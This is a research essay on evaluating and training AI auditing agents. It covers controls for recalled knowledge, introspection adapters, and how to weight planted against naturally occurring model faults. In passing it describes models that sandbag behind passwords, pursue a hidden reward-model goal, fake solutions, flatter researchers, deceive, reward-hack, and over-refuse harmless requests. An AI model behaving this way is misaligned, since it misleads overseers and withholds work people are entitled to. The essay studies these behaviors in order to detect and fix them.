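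A useful control for an audit is to ask the agent to guess the faults of an unnamed chat model. Flattery and excessive refusals are good guesses for almost any assistant, and an agent with ten guesses can cover many common faults. If the agent scores 0.40 without the model's name and 0.65 with it, knowing the name adds 0.25.

The name-only test misses anything the agent recalls only after seeing evidence. An agent might not connect "Gemma 3 27B" with distress until it reads a desperate apology, and then recall the whole paper. The test also can't detect whether the target was trained on text about itself, because the agent never talks to the target.

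### Hiding or swapping the name

Researchers can also give the agent access to the target model but hide the model's name. They have to remove the name from the instructions, file names and configuration, and stop the target from revealing it. If the agent's score falls, it was probably relying on the name.

An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the agent may still recognize the target's style. Hiding the name can also change the target's behavior. A system prompt that tells Qwen3 to call itself something else might make it more or less willing to discuss politics, so researchers should measure the behavior again under the new name. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their disguised software. When a disguise changed the code, they ran the original tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

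Swapping the models' names gives clearer evidence. Researchers can tell the agent that Qwen3 is Llama 3.3 and vice versa. If the agent then reports Chinese political censorship in the model labeled Qwen3, which is really Llama, it is relying on the label. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses the same logic on other tasks. It compares an agent's results when given the correct answer with its results when given a matching wrong one, which shows whether the score depends on the information supplied.

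An agent can pass the swap test by noticing that the label is wrong, for example because the target's output names Alibaba as its developer. It may then recall the right paper. Passing therefore shows that the agent doesn't trust labels blindly, but not that it discovered the behavior for itself.

### Using a sibling and asking for transcripts

A sibling is a closely related model that lacks the behavior, such as the version of Gemma 3 that researchers trained to stay calm. The agent audits both models and gets credit only if it reports distress in the original and not in the calm version. The benign models in Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage test served a similar purpose.

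The sibling has to lack the exact behavior being tested. The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 produces political falsehoods far less often than the full model, so it could serve as a sibling for testing those, but not for testing refusals.

The sibling test shows whether an agent checks its hypothesis, but not whether the hypothesis came from memory or investigation. An agent that remembers the Gemma paper can pass by repeatedly rejecting each model's answers and seeing which one's responses become distressed. It may also have read about the sibling, since the same paper often describes both models.

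Requiring fresh transcripts has a similar limit. An agent that must support its report with prompts and replies from the current audit can't rely on memory alone, but if it remembers the censorship, it can get the transcript it needs by asking one question about Tiananmen.

*LiveBrowseComp* checks for recall by tracing the key information in each search query to the place where it first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the agent's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. Researchers could apply this method to audits by checking whether a subject such as Chinese politics first appears in the target's replies or in the agent's reasoning.

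That wouldn't completely separate memory from skill, because a good auditor also starts with a list of common problems to check. An agent may also remember something without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Keeping the answer away from the agent

An agent can't have read about a model released after the agent's training cutoff. *LiveBrowseComp* shows how well recent information can prevent recall. Its 335 questions depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, no agent could answer more than 2% of them, while agents had answered up to 44.5% of the questions in an older benchmark, BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both, so the new questions weren't simply harder.

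An agent can guess a recent model's behavior more easily than a recent fact, because new models resemble old ones. Qwen3.5 censors Chinese politics as Qwen3 does, so an agent that has read only about Qwen3 could guess this correctly. Using recent models therefore works best as a defense when the behavior is new to the model family. Cutoff dates can also be hard to establish. Yang and colleagues found no documented cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two models they tested.

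Researchers can instead keep an older agent for testing, like the one in the Zhuhai experiment, but an older agent's score is weak evidence of how well the newest one investigates.

An embargo keeps a finding private until researchers have used it as a test. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers write their material privately, protect it with passwords when they share it, and include canary strings. Canary strings are unique pieces of text that let developers find a document in their training data and remove it, but they only work if developers filter for them.

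Embargoes on natural cases cause problems that embargoes on planted ones don't. People are already using the model, so keeping a dangerous behavior secret delays a warning to them. Secrecy also makes independent replication harder, so the answer key is less reliable. Embargoes therefore make the most sense for harmless oddities, and for a limited time.

Blocking the web prevents the agent from looking up the answer. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches based on 20 SWE-bench problems, and 35 of them returned a page linked to the problem among the top ten results. Seven led directly to the solution. If an audit needs the web for other reasons, researchers can record every search and page visit and check them afterwards. Neither measure affects what the agent learned in training. Telling the agent to ignore what it knows isn't reliable either, because nobody can verify that it has done so, although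 *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that models became much less accurate on questions about software when they received this instruction.

Researchers can still test an agent on unpublished details after the main finding is public. For example, if the answer key lists Tülu 3's denial of true inventions, they could ask the agent whether the model also denies true scientific discoveries, and how often. They can measure the answer just before the test.

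Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large supply of such questions in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their program, CHIVE, finds unexpected, unplanted behaviors in ordinary transcripts, edits the prompts, and collects 30 new responses to measure whether each edit changes the behavior. Another agent then has to predict the measured result.

Their results also show why such questions need a control. Agents that could use tools to read the target's activations predicted no better than agents that only saw the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published model reports lack this comparison, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added. For an audit, the control would be an agent that has read the published description of the behavior but can't talk to the target. If it predicts the new details as well as an agent that can, the questions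 don't require an investigation. Even good questions of this kind only test whether an agent can work out the details of a known behavior, not whether it would have noticed the behavior.

### When prior knowledge is useful

In a real audit, the agent should use everything it knows. Someone auditing a new Qwen model, for example, should read about the censorship in previous ones and check for it early. Hiding this information would make the audit worse, because an agent that remembers it will save time and may catch a problem it would otherwise miss.

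A score that includes prior knowledge doesn't measure investigation alone. In the earlier example, 0.80 is a fair estimate of how well the agent audits models whose faults are well documented. For a model with an unfamiliar fault, 0.43 is a better guess, though it may also be off, because the behaviors the agent couldn't name may be harder or easier to find than new ones. Reports on auditing agents should therefore give the name-only score next to the score with access. With only ten cases, though, a difference of 0.15 is one or two behaviors and could easily be chance.

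## What do agents learn from planted cases, natural cases and a mixture?

Training on planted cases could teach an agent to investigate, or only to recognize planted cases. The closest evidence comes from an auditing tool rather than an agent. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with planted behaviors to teach language models to describe their own unusual behaviors.

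### Training models to report on themselves

An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that an auditor adds to a target model before asking it whether it has any unusual habits. To train one, Shenoy and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B and made 682 planted models in eight categories. One mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and others play harmful or harmless characters. They then trained a single adapter, A, to work on all of these models by minimizing

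L(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original Llama, Δᵢ is the change that planted behavior i, x is a question about the model's behavior, and y is a correct description of behavior i. Only the adapter, A, changes during training. The loss is low when each model, with the adapter added, assigns high probability to the correct description of its own behavior. Since the same A has to produce a different answer for each model, memorizing one description doesn't help.

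A second stage used DPO to discourage invented reports. The team had the adapter describe models it hadn't trained on, and a judge rated each description's accuracy from 1 to 10. In each pair, the preferred description scored at least 7 and the rejected one scored at least two points lower.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter found the planted behavior in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller on the corrected version of AuditBench, where the best earlier tool reached 58.0%.

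### What transferred to other planted models

Shenoy and colleagues also varied the number of behavior categories in the training set, using Qwen3 14B. They measured how often a model correctly described its behavior when asked directly. On new behaviors from the same categories as the training set, the rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then leveled off.

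Most of what the adapter learned therefore applied to models like the ones it had trained on. Adding more models of the same kinds also helped little. In an experiment on Llama, training on 40% of the planted behaviors gave the same AuditBench performance as training on all of them. A team with a thousand planted cases may gain more from a few made in a new way than from another thousand of the same kinds.

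The adapter's reports also resembled its training examples when they shouldn't have. The UK's AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they can. The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of these models' responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, but it usually got the details wrong. For example, it might report that a model answered questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password, because the sandbagging models in its training set had passwords.

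Another test used a model with 52 planted habits, all serving a hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model. The model's answers disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it, but never the goal. The adapter was trained on descriptions that each covered one main behavior. A released model has many habits, some with a common cause, so an agent trained on cases with one answer each may stop too early or miss the common cause.

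### Behaviors that were already there

An introspection adapter normally reports changes that someone made to the original model, but in a natural case the original model already had the behavior. Shenoy and colleagues imitated a natural case by using an AuditBench model as the original. They planted other behaviors on top of it, trained an adapter to report those, and then asked the original AuditBench model about its own behavior.

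The team tested two behaviors: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. When the behavior was already in the starting model, the model reported it 8% and 10% of the time. When the team added the same behaviors after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported the behavior.

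This suggests training on planted changes can help a little with older behaviors, but much less than with new ones. The evidence about natural cases is only indirect, because researchers had planted the older behaviors too. Both came from narrow training on example transcripts, which may have left traces that a released model doesn't have.

The original Llama is closer to a natural case, and the adapter did badly on it. Many of its reports were made up, based on behaviors in its training set. The team had no benign version of Llama 70B to use as a control, so it couldn't measure the adapter's false alarm rate.

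Some people object that the adapter shifts a model into a persona that would confess even when it had done nothing, rather than making the model introspect. On Qwen3 14B, a minimal adapter in one layer kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, so the training probably brings out an ability the model already has, which fits this objection. In a small outside test, steering Llama toward the role of a spy, without the adapter, produced about as many correct confessions as the adapter did.

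A persona that tends to confess could explain how readily the model confesses and many of its false confessions, but not how it gets specific details right. The two explanations are compatible, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter causes introspection in the strict sense. An auditor mostly needs to know how much more often a model reports a behavior when it has it than when it doesn't.

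Adding natural cases to the adapter's training set wouldn't be simple. All the training models have to share a base model, so Gemma's distress and Qwen3's censorship would each need a separate adapter. An auditing agent that works through chat could train on both.

### AI agents that fixed unplanted failures

AI agents can also make progress on failures that nobody planted. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the resulting score to choose what to try next.

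The failures were already present in the released models. For each failure, Chen and colleagues considered only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every relevant safety benchmark. A higher score would have left little to fix, and a lower one might have meant that the model couldn't do the task at all. From these, they chose the model with the most room to improve, such as Gemma 2 2B for deception and Qwen3.5 2B for sycophancy.

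For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is 17%. This discourages an agent from neglecting the hardest benchmark. A method also failed if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

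According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In the team's tests, the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all of the multi-turn audits with Petri.

Agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that transferred to others. When agents trained against only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with jailbreaks. Three teams of agents each improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods had almost no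 average effect on the other benchmarks.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a better model. For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the Petri audit as the top-ranked one. Similarly, an agent's score on its training cases could keep rising after the agent had stopped getting better at audits.

These results show that unplanted failures can give agents a useful score to work toward. But Chen's agents knew which failure to fix, so they didn't learn to discover failures. They improved their methods by trial and error, without updates to their parameters. Neither Chen nor Shenoy trained an auditing agent on a mixture of planted and natural cases, or tested how large the natural share should be. The best available guides to the right share are learning theory and experiments in other fields.

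### A theory of scarce and plentiful data

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies a similar problem, in which a learner has many labeled examples from a source domain but only a few from the target domain, where it has to perform well. In auditing, planted cases would be the source and natural cases the target.

Suppose that training gives natural cases a total weight of α and planted cases a weight of 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theory gives this limit on the learner's error:

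error on natural cases ≤ lowest possible error + sampling term + difference term

sampling term = 4 √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) × √[(2d log(2(m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / m]

difference term = 2(1 − α)(g/2 + u + λ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of cases with an answer key, and β is the fraction of them that are natural. If α = β, every case counts equally.
- d measures how many different rules the learner could represent. A more flexible learner needs more data, because it can more easily fit accidents in its training set.
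- g measures how different the two kinds of cases look to the learner. Half of g is the largest possible difference, between natural and planted cases, in how often two of the learner's rules disagree.
- u allows for error in estimating g from a limited sample.
- λ is the combined error, on planted and natural cases, of the single rule that does best on both together.

The lowest possible error is what the learner's best rule for natural cases would achieve. No choice of α can reduce it.

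λ would be large if planted and natural cases required opposite habits. Ignoring refusals, for example, helps on AuditBench but hurts on a censored model. Having more planted cases wouldn't fix this. An agent that can tell which kind of model it is auditing could follow a different rule for each, which would make λ smaller.

Researchers can estimate g without any answer keys. Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell unlabeled source examples from unlabeled target examples, and used its accuracy to approximate how much the two sets differ. Researchers could try the same with transcripts from planted models and ordinary released models.

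### An example with 10 natural and 1,000 planted cases

A larger α makes the difference term smaller, because training relies less on planted cases. But it also makes the sampling term larger, because a few natural cases then have a big influence. The sampling term depends on the weights as if the learner had this many equally weighted examples:

n = 1 / [α²/10 + (1 − α)²/1,000]

| Total weight on natural cases (α) | Weight of one natural case, in planted cases | Effective number of examples (n) |
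|---|---|---|
| 1% (all cases equal) | 1 | 1,010 |
| 10% | 11 | 552 |
| 25% | 33 | 147 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 |
| 100% | Planted cases ignored | 10 |

Splitting the total weight evenly between natural and planted cases would leave the learner with the equivalent of 40 examples. Giving natural cases 10% of the weight keeps the equivalent of more than half the examples and makes each natural case count 11 times as much as a planted one.

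The best weight depends on how flexible the learner is and how much the two kinds of cases differ. If A is the sum g/2 + u + λ, the important quantity is K = d/A². Once there are at least K natural cases, the theory recommends ignoring the planted ones. With fewer, Ben-David and colleagues give a formula for the best α. With 10 natural and 1,000 planted cases, it gives:

- 100% if K is 10 or less
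- 10.8% if K is 20
- 4.3% if K is 100
- 1.5% if K is 3,130, the value from their own example of classifying product reviews

So unless planted cases are nearly useless, the formula gives natural cases a small weight, though usually more than their 1% share of the data.

Nobody knows what K would be for an auditing agent, so none of these percentages is a recommendation. The theory covers a learner that sorts independent examples into two classes, whereas an auditing agent chooses its own questions and writes a report. The ten natural cases aren't independent either. The bound is also very loose. Ben-David and colleagues say that even their 1,600 labeled reviews per product type were far too few for the bound to produce meaningful numbers.

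The bound was still a useful guide to the direction of the effects. In the experiments, the actual error changed with α roughly as the bound predicted, and the weight that minimized the bound also gave a low error. The best weight on the target data rose with the amount of target data.

### Evidence from robots

Robotics researchers have a similar problem, because demonstrations on real robots are harder to collect than simulated ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped object into position. They combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, and varied the probability of drawing a real demonstration during training.

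| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data. Simulated data were therefore most useful when real data were scarce, and natural cases are scarce too. Even a small amount of real data helped, since performance dropped sharply as the share of real data approached zero. In further tests, adding simulated data improved performance up to a point, after which only more real data helped.

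Mixing also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. Wei and colleagues tried adding a final stage on real data alone after training on a mixture, but it didn't consistently help, and they suspect it sometimes caused overfitting.

The best robots had learned to tell simulation from reality. Making the simulated images perfectly realistic hurt performance, because the robot could no longer tell which setting it was in, and the physics of each required different movements. Giving the robot this information directly helped. This fits the point about λ. An auditing agent may do better if it can recognize a planted model and use different methods on it, as long as it also learns methods that work on natural ones.

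Other robotics work also relies mostly on simulation. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) combines weighted losses on a small real dataset and a much larger simulated one, and *HyperSim* (2026) takes only a small share of its training samples from real data. The best share of real data is hard to predict because, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), changing it affects performance in two separate ways at once.

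The analogy has serious limits. Wei's ten real demonstrations all show the task the robot was tested on, while ten natural cases are more like single demonstrations of different tasks. The robot also learned by imitating correct movements at every step, but an auditing agent in reinforcement learning may get only a score at the end. Finally, an agent can get a perfect score on a familiar case by remembering its answer key, whereas a robot gains nothing from remembering one demonstration's answer.

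### Three ways to use natural cases

Researchers can train the agent on planted cases and use the natural cases only once, as a final test. This gives the cleanest test of whether training on planted cases transfers to natural ones, but the agent learns nothing from the natural cases. The test also loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the agent in response to the results. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using their held-out benchmark to choose among the best methods. They then ran the Petri audits on the chosen method and made no further selections.

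**Natural cases can be a small, weighted share of training**, with the agent seeing them throughout and repeating each one more often than each planted case. The robot experiments support this design, and so does the theory unless planted cases are nearly useless. The main danger is memorization. If 10% of 10,000 training attempts use the ten natural cases, the agent audits each of them 100 times, compared with nine times for each of 1,000 planted cases. It could easily learn to report censorship of Chinese politics whenever a model sounds like Qwen. Any mistake in a natural case's answer key would also affect the reward 100 times.

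Natural cases can serve as a late training stage, after the agent has learned basic skills on planted cases, such as asking follow-up questions and checking a hypothesis. Researchers can save a copy of the agent before the last stage and compare it with the final agent to see what that stage changed. But if the last stage uses only ten cases, the agent may memorize them and lose some of its earlier skills. Keeping some planted cases in the last stage would reduce this risk. Wei's results are evidence against training in separate stages, but they come from a single robot task.

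A natural case is not a fair test of an agent that has trained on it. Splitting ten cases into five for training and five for testing would leave too few for either. A better approach would be to rotate the cases, using each one to test an agent that never trained on it or on closely related cases.

### Models with nothing to find

All three designs need models without the behavior. If every training model has a problem, an agent never benefits from reporting that it found nothing, so it learns to always report something. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which invented behaviors for the original Llama, may be an example of this.

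Chen's experiments on larger models show that a score that counts only one kind of error can strongly distort the result. The agents tried to make a 32B model safer on ten measures at once, and a separate check rejected any version that refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that failed the checks, 69 failed this one. Without it, one of those 69 would have won, with a safety score more than twice that of the best version that passed. An auditing agent that gets no penalty for false alarms has a similar incentive to report too much.

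Training on too many benign models could make the adapter worse at describing misaligned ones. When Shenoy and colleagues added 100 models that played harmless characters to the adapter's training, the average rate at which it correctly described misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many similar, harmless models taught the adapter not to report harmful behavior. Using fewer benign models of more kinds might avoid this.

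The benign models also have to resemble the models with bad behavior. If every planted model has had extra fine-tuning and every benign model is an untouched release, the agent can learn to detect fine-tuning instead of bad behavior. It would then miss natural cases, which lack that fine-tuning. A good benign set would include untouched releases, models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and siblings such as the calm version of Gemma.

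Every released model has some odd habits, so "nothing to find" should mean only that the model lacks the behaviors in the answer key. Any other behavior an agent reports still needs testing. Even a simple paired test can be informative. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent wrote tests for a given behavior, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it.

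### An experiment that could decide

To compare the designs, researchers could train copies of the same agent in five ways, with the same tools, judge and number of attempts:

1. Planted cases only.
2. Planted cases, with 10% of attempts on ten additional planted behaviors made with new training methods.
3. Planted cases, with 2% of attempts on natural cases throughout.
4. Planted cases, with 10% of attempts on natural cases throughout.
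5. Planted cases for the first 90% of attempts, and natural cases for the last 10%.

In all five versions, a quarter of the models should be benign, and the percentages above would apply to the remaining attempts. The second version is needed because natural cases add variety as well as realism. Variety alone helped the introspection adapter, so an agent might improve as much from ten new kinds of planted case as from natural cases. Comparing the fourth and fifth versions would isolate the effect of timing, because both include the same number of attempts on natural cases.

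The ten natural cases form five groups, with the Tülu 3 habits in one and the Chinese censorship cases in another. Researchers would train on four groups and test on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. With three training runs per condition, the first two versions need three runs each and the other three need 15 each, for a total of 51.

Every agent should also audit new planted behaviors, including some made by distillation or by changing a full DPO stage, and benign models that weren't in its training. The main result would be the share of unfamiliar natural behaviors the agent finds, reported with its false alarm rate and its score when given only the model's name.

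With only five groups, this experiment could detect a very large effect but not a moderate one. Suppose that 30% of all natural behaviors are found only by the agent trained on a mixture, and 10% only by the agent trained on planted cases. Researchers would need about 76 independent natural cases to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Wei and colleagues had a similar problem, since testing a real robot is slow. They used a second, more realistic simulator in place of the real world, which let them run 200 trials per robot instead of 20, and the results mostly agreed with the real ones. Auditing researchers could do the same by using models with planted LoRA adapters, which take little compute to train, as the plentiful source, and models that learned a behavior during a full DPO stage as stand-ins for natural cases. They could make as many stand-ins as their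 compute allows and so measure the effect of each mixing ratio precisely. They could then check the most promising ratios on the real natural cases.

Different results would favor different designs:

- If the agents trained on natural cases do better on unfamiliar groups than both planted-only versions, natural cases belong in training. The comparison between the fourth and fifth versions would then show whether to mix them in or save them for the end.
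- If ten new kinds of planted case help just as much, researchers should make more varied planted cases and keep the natural ones for testing.
- If training on natural cases helps only with other behaviors from the same group, such as a fifth habit of Tülu 3, the agent has probably learned about particular models rather than how to audit.
- If it finds more behaviors but also raises more false alarms on benign models, the agent may only have become readier to report something, and the comparison should be repeated with a stronger penalty for false reports.
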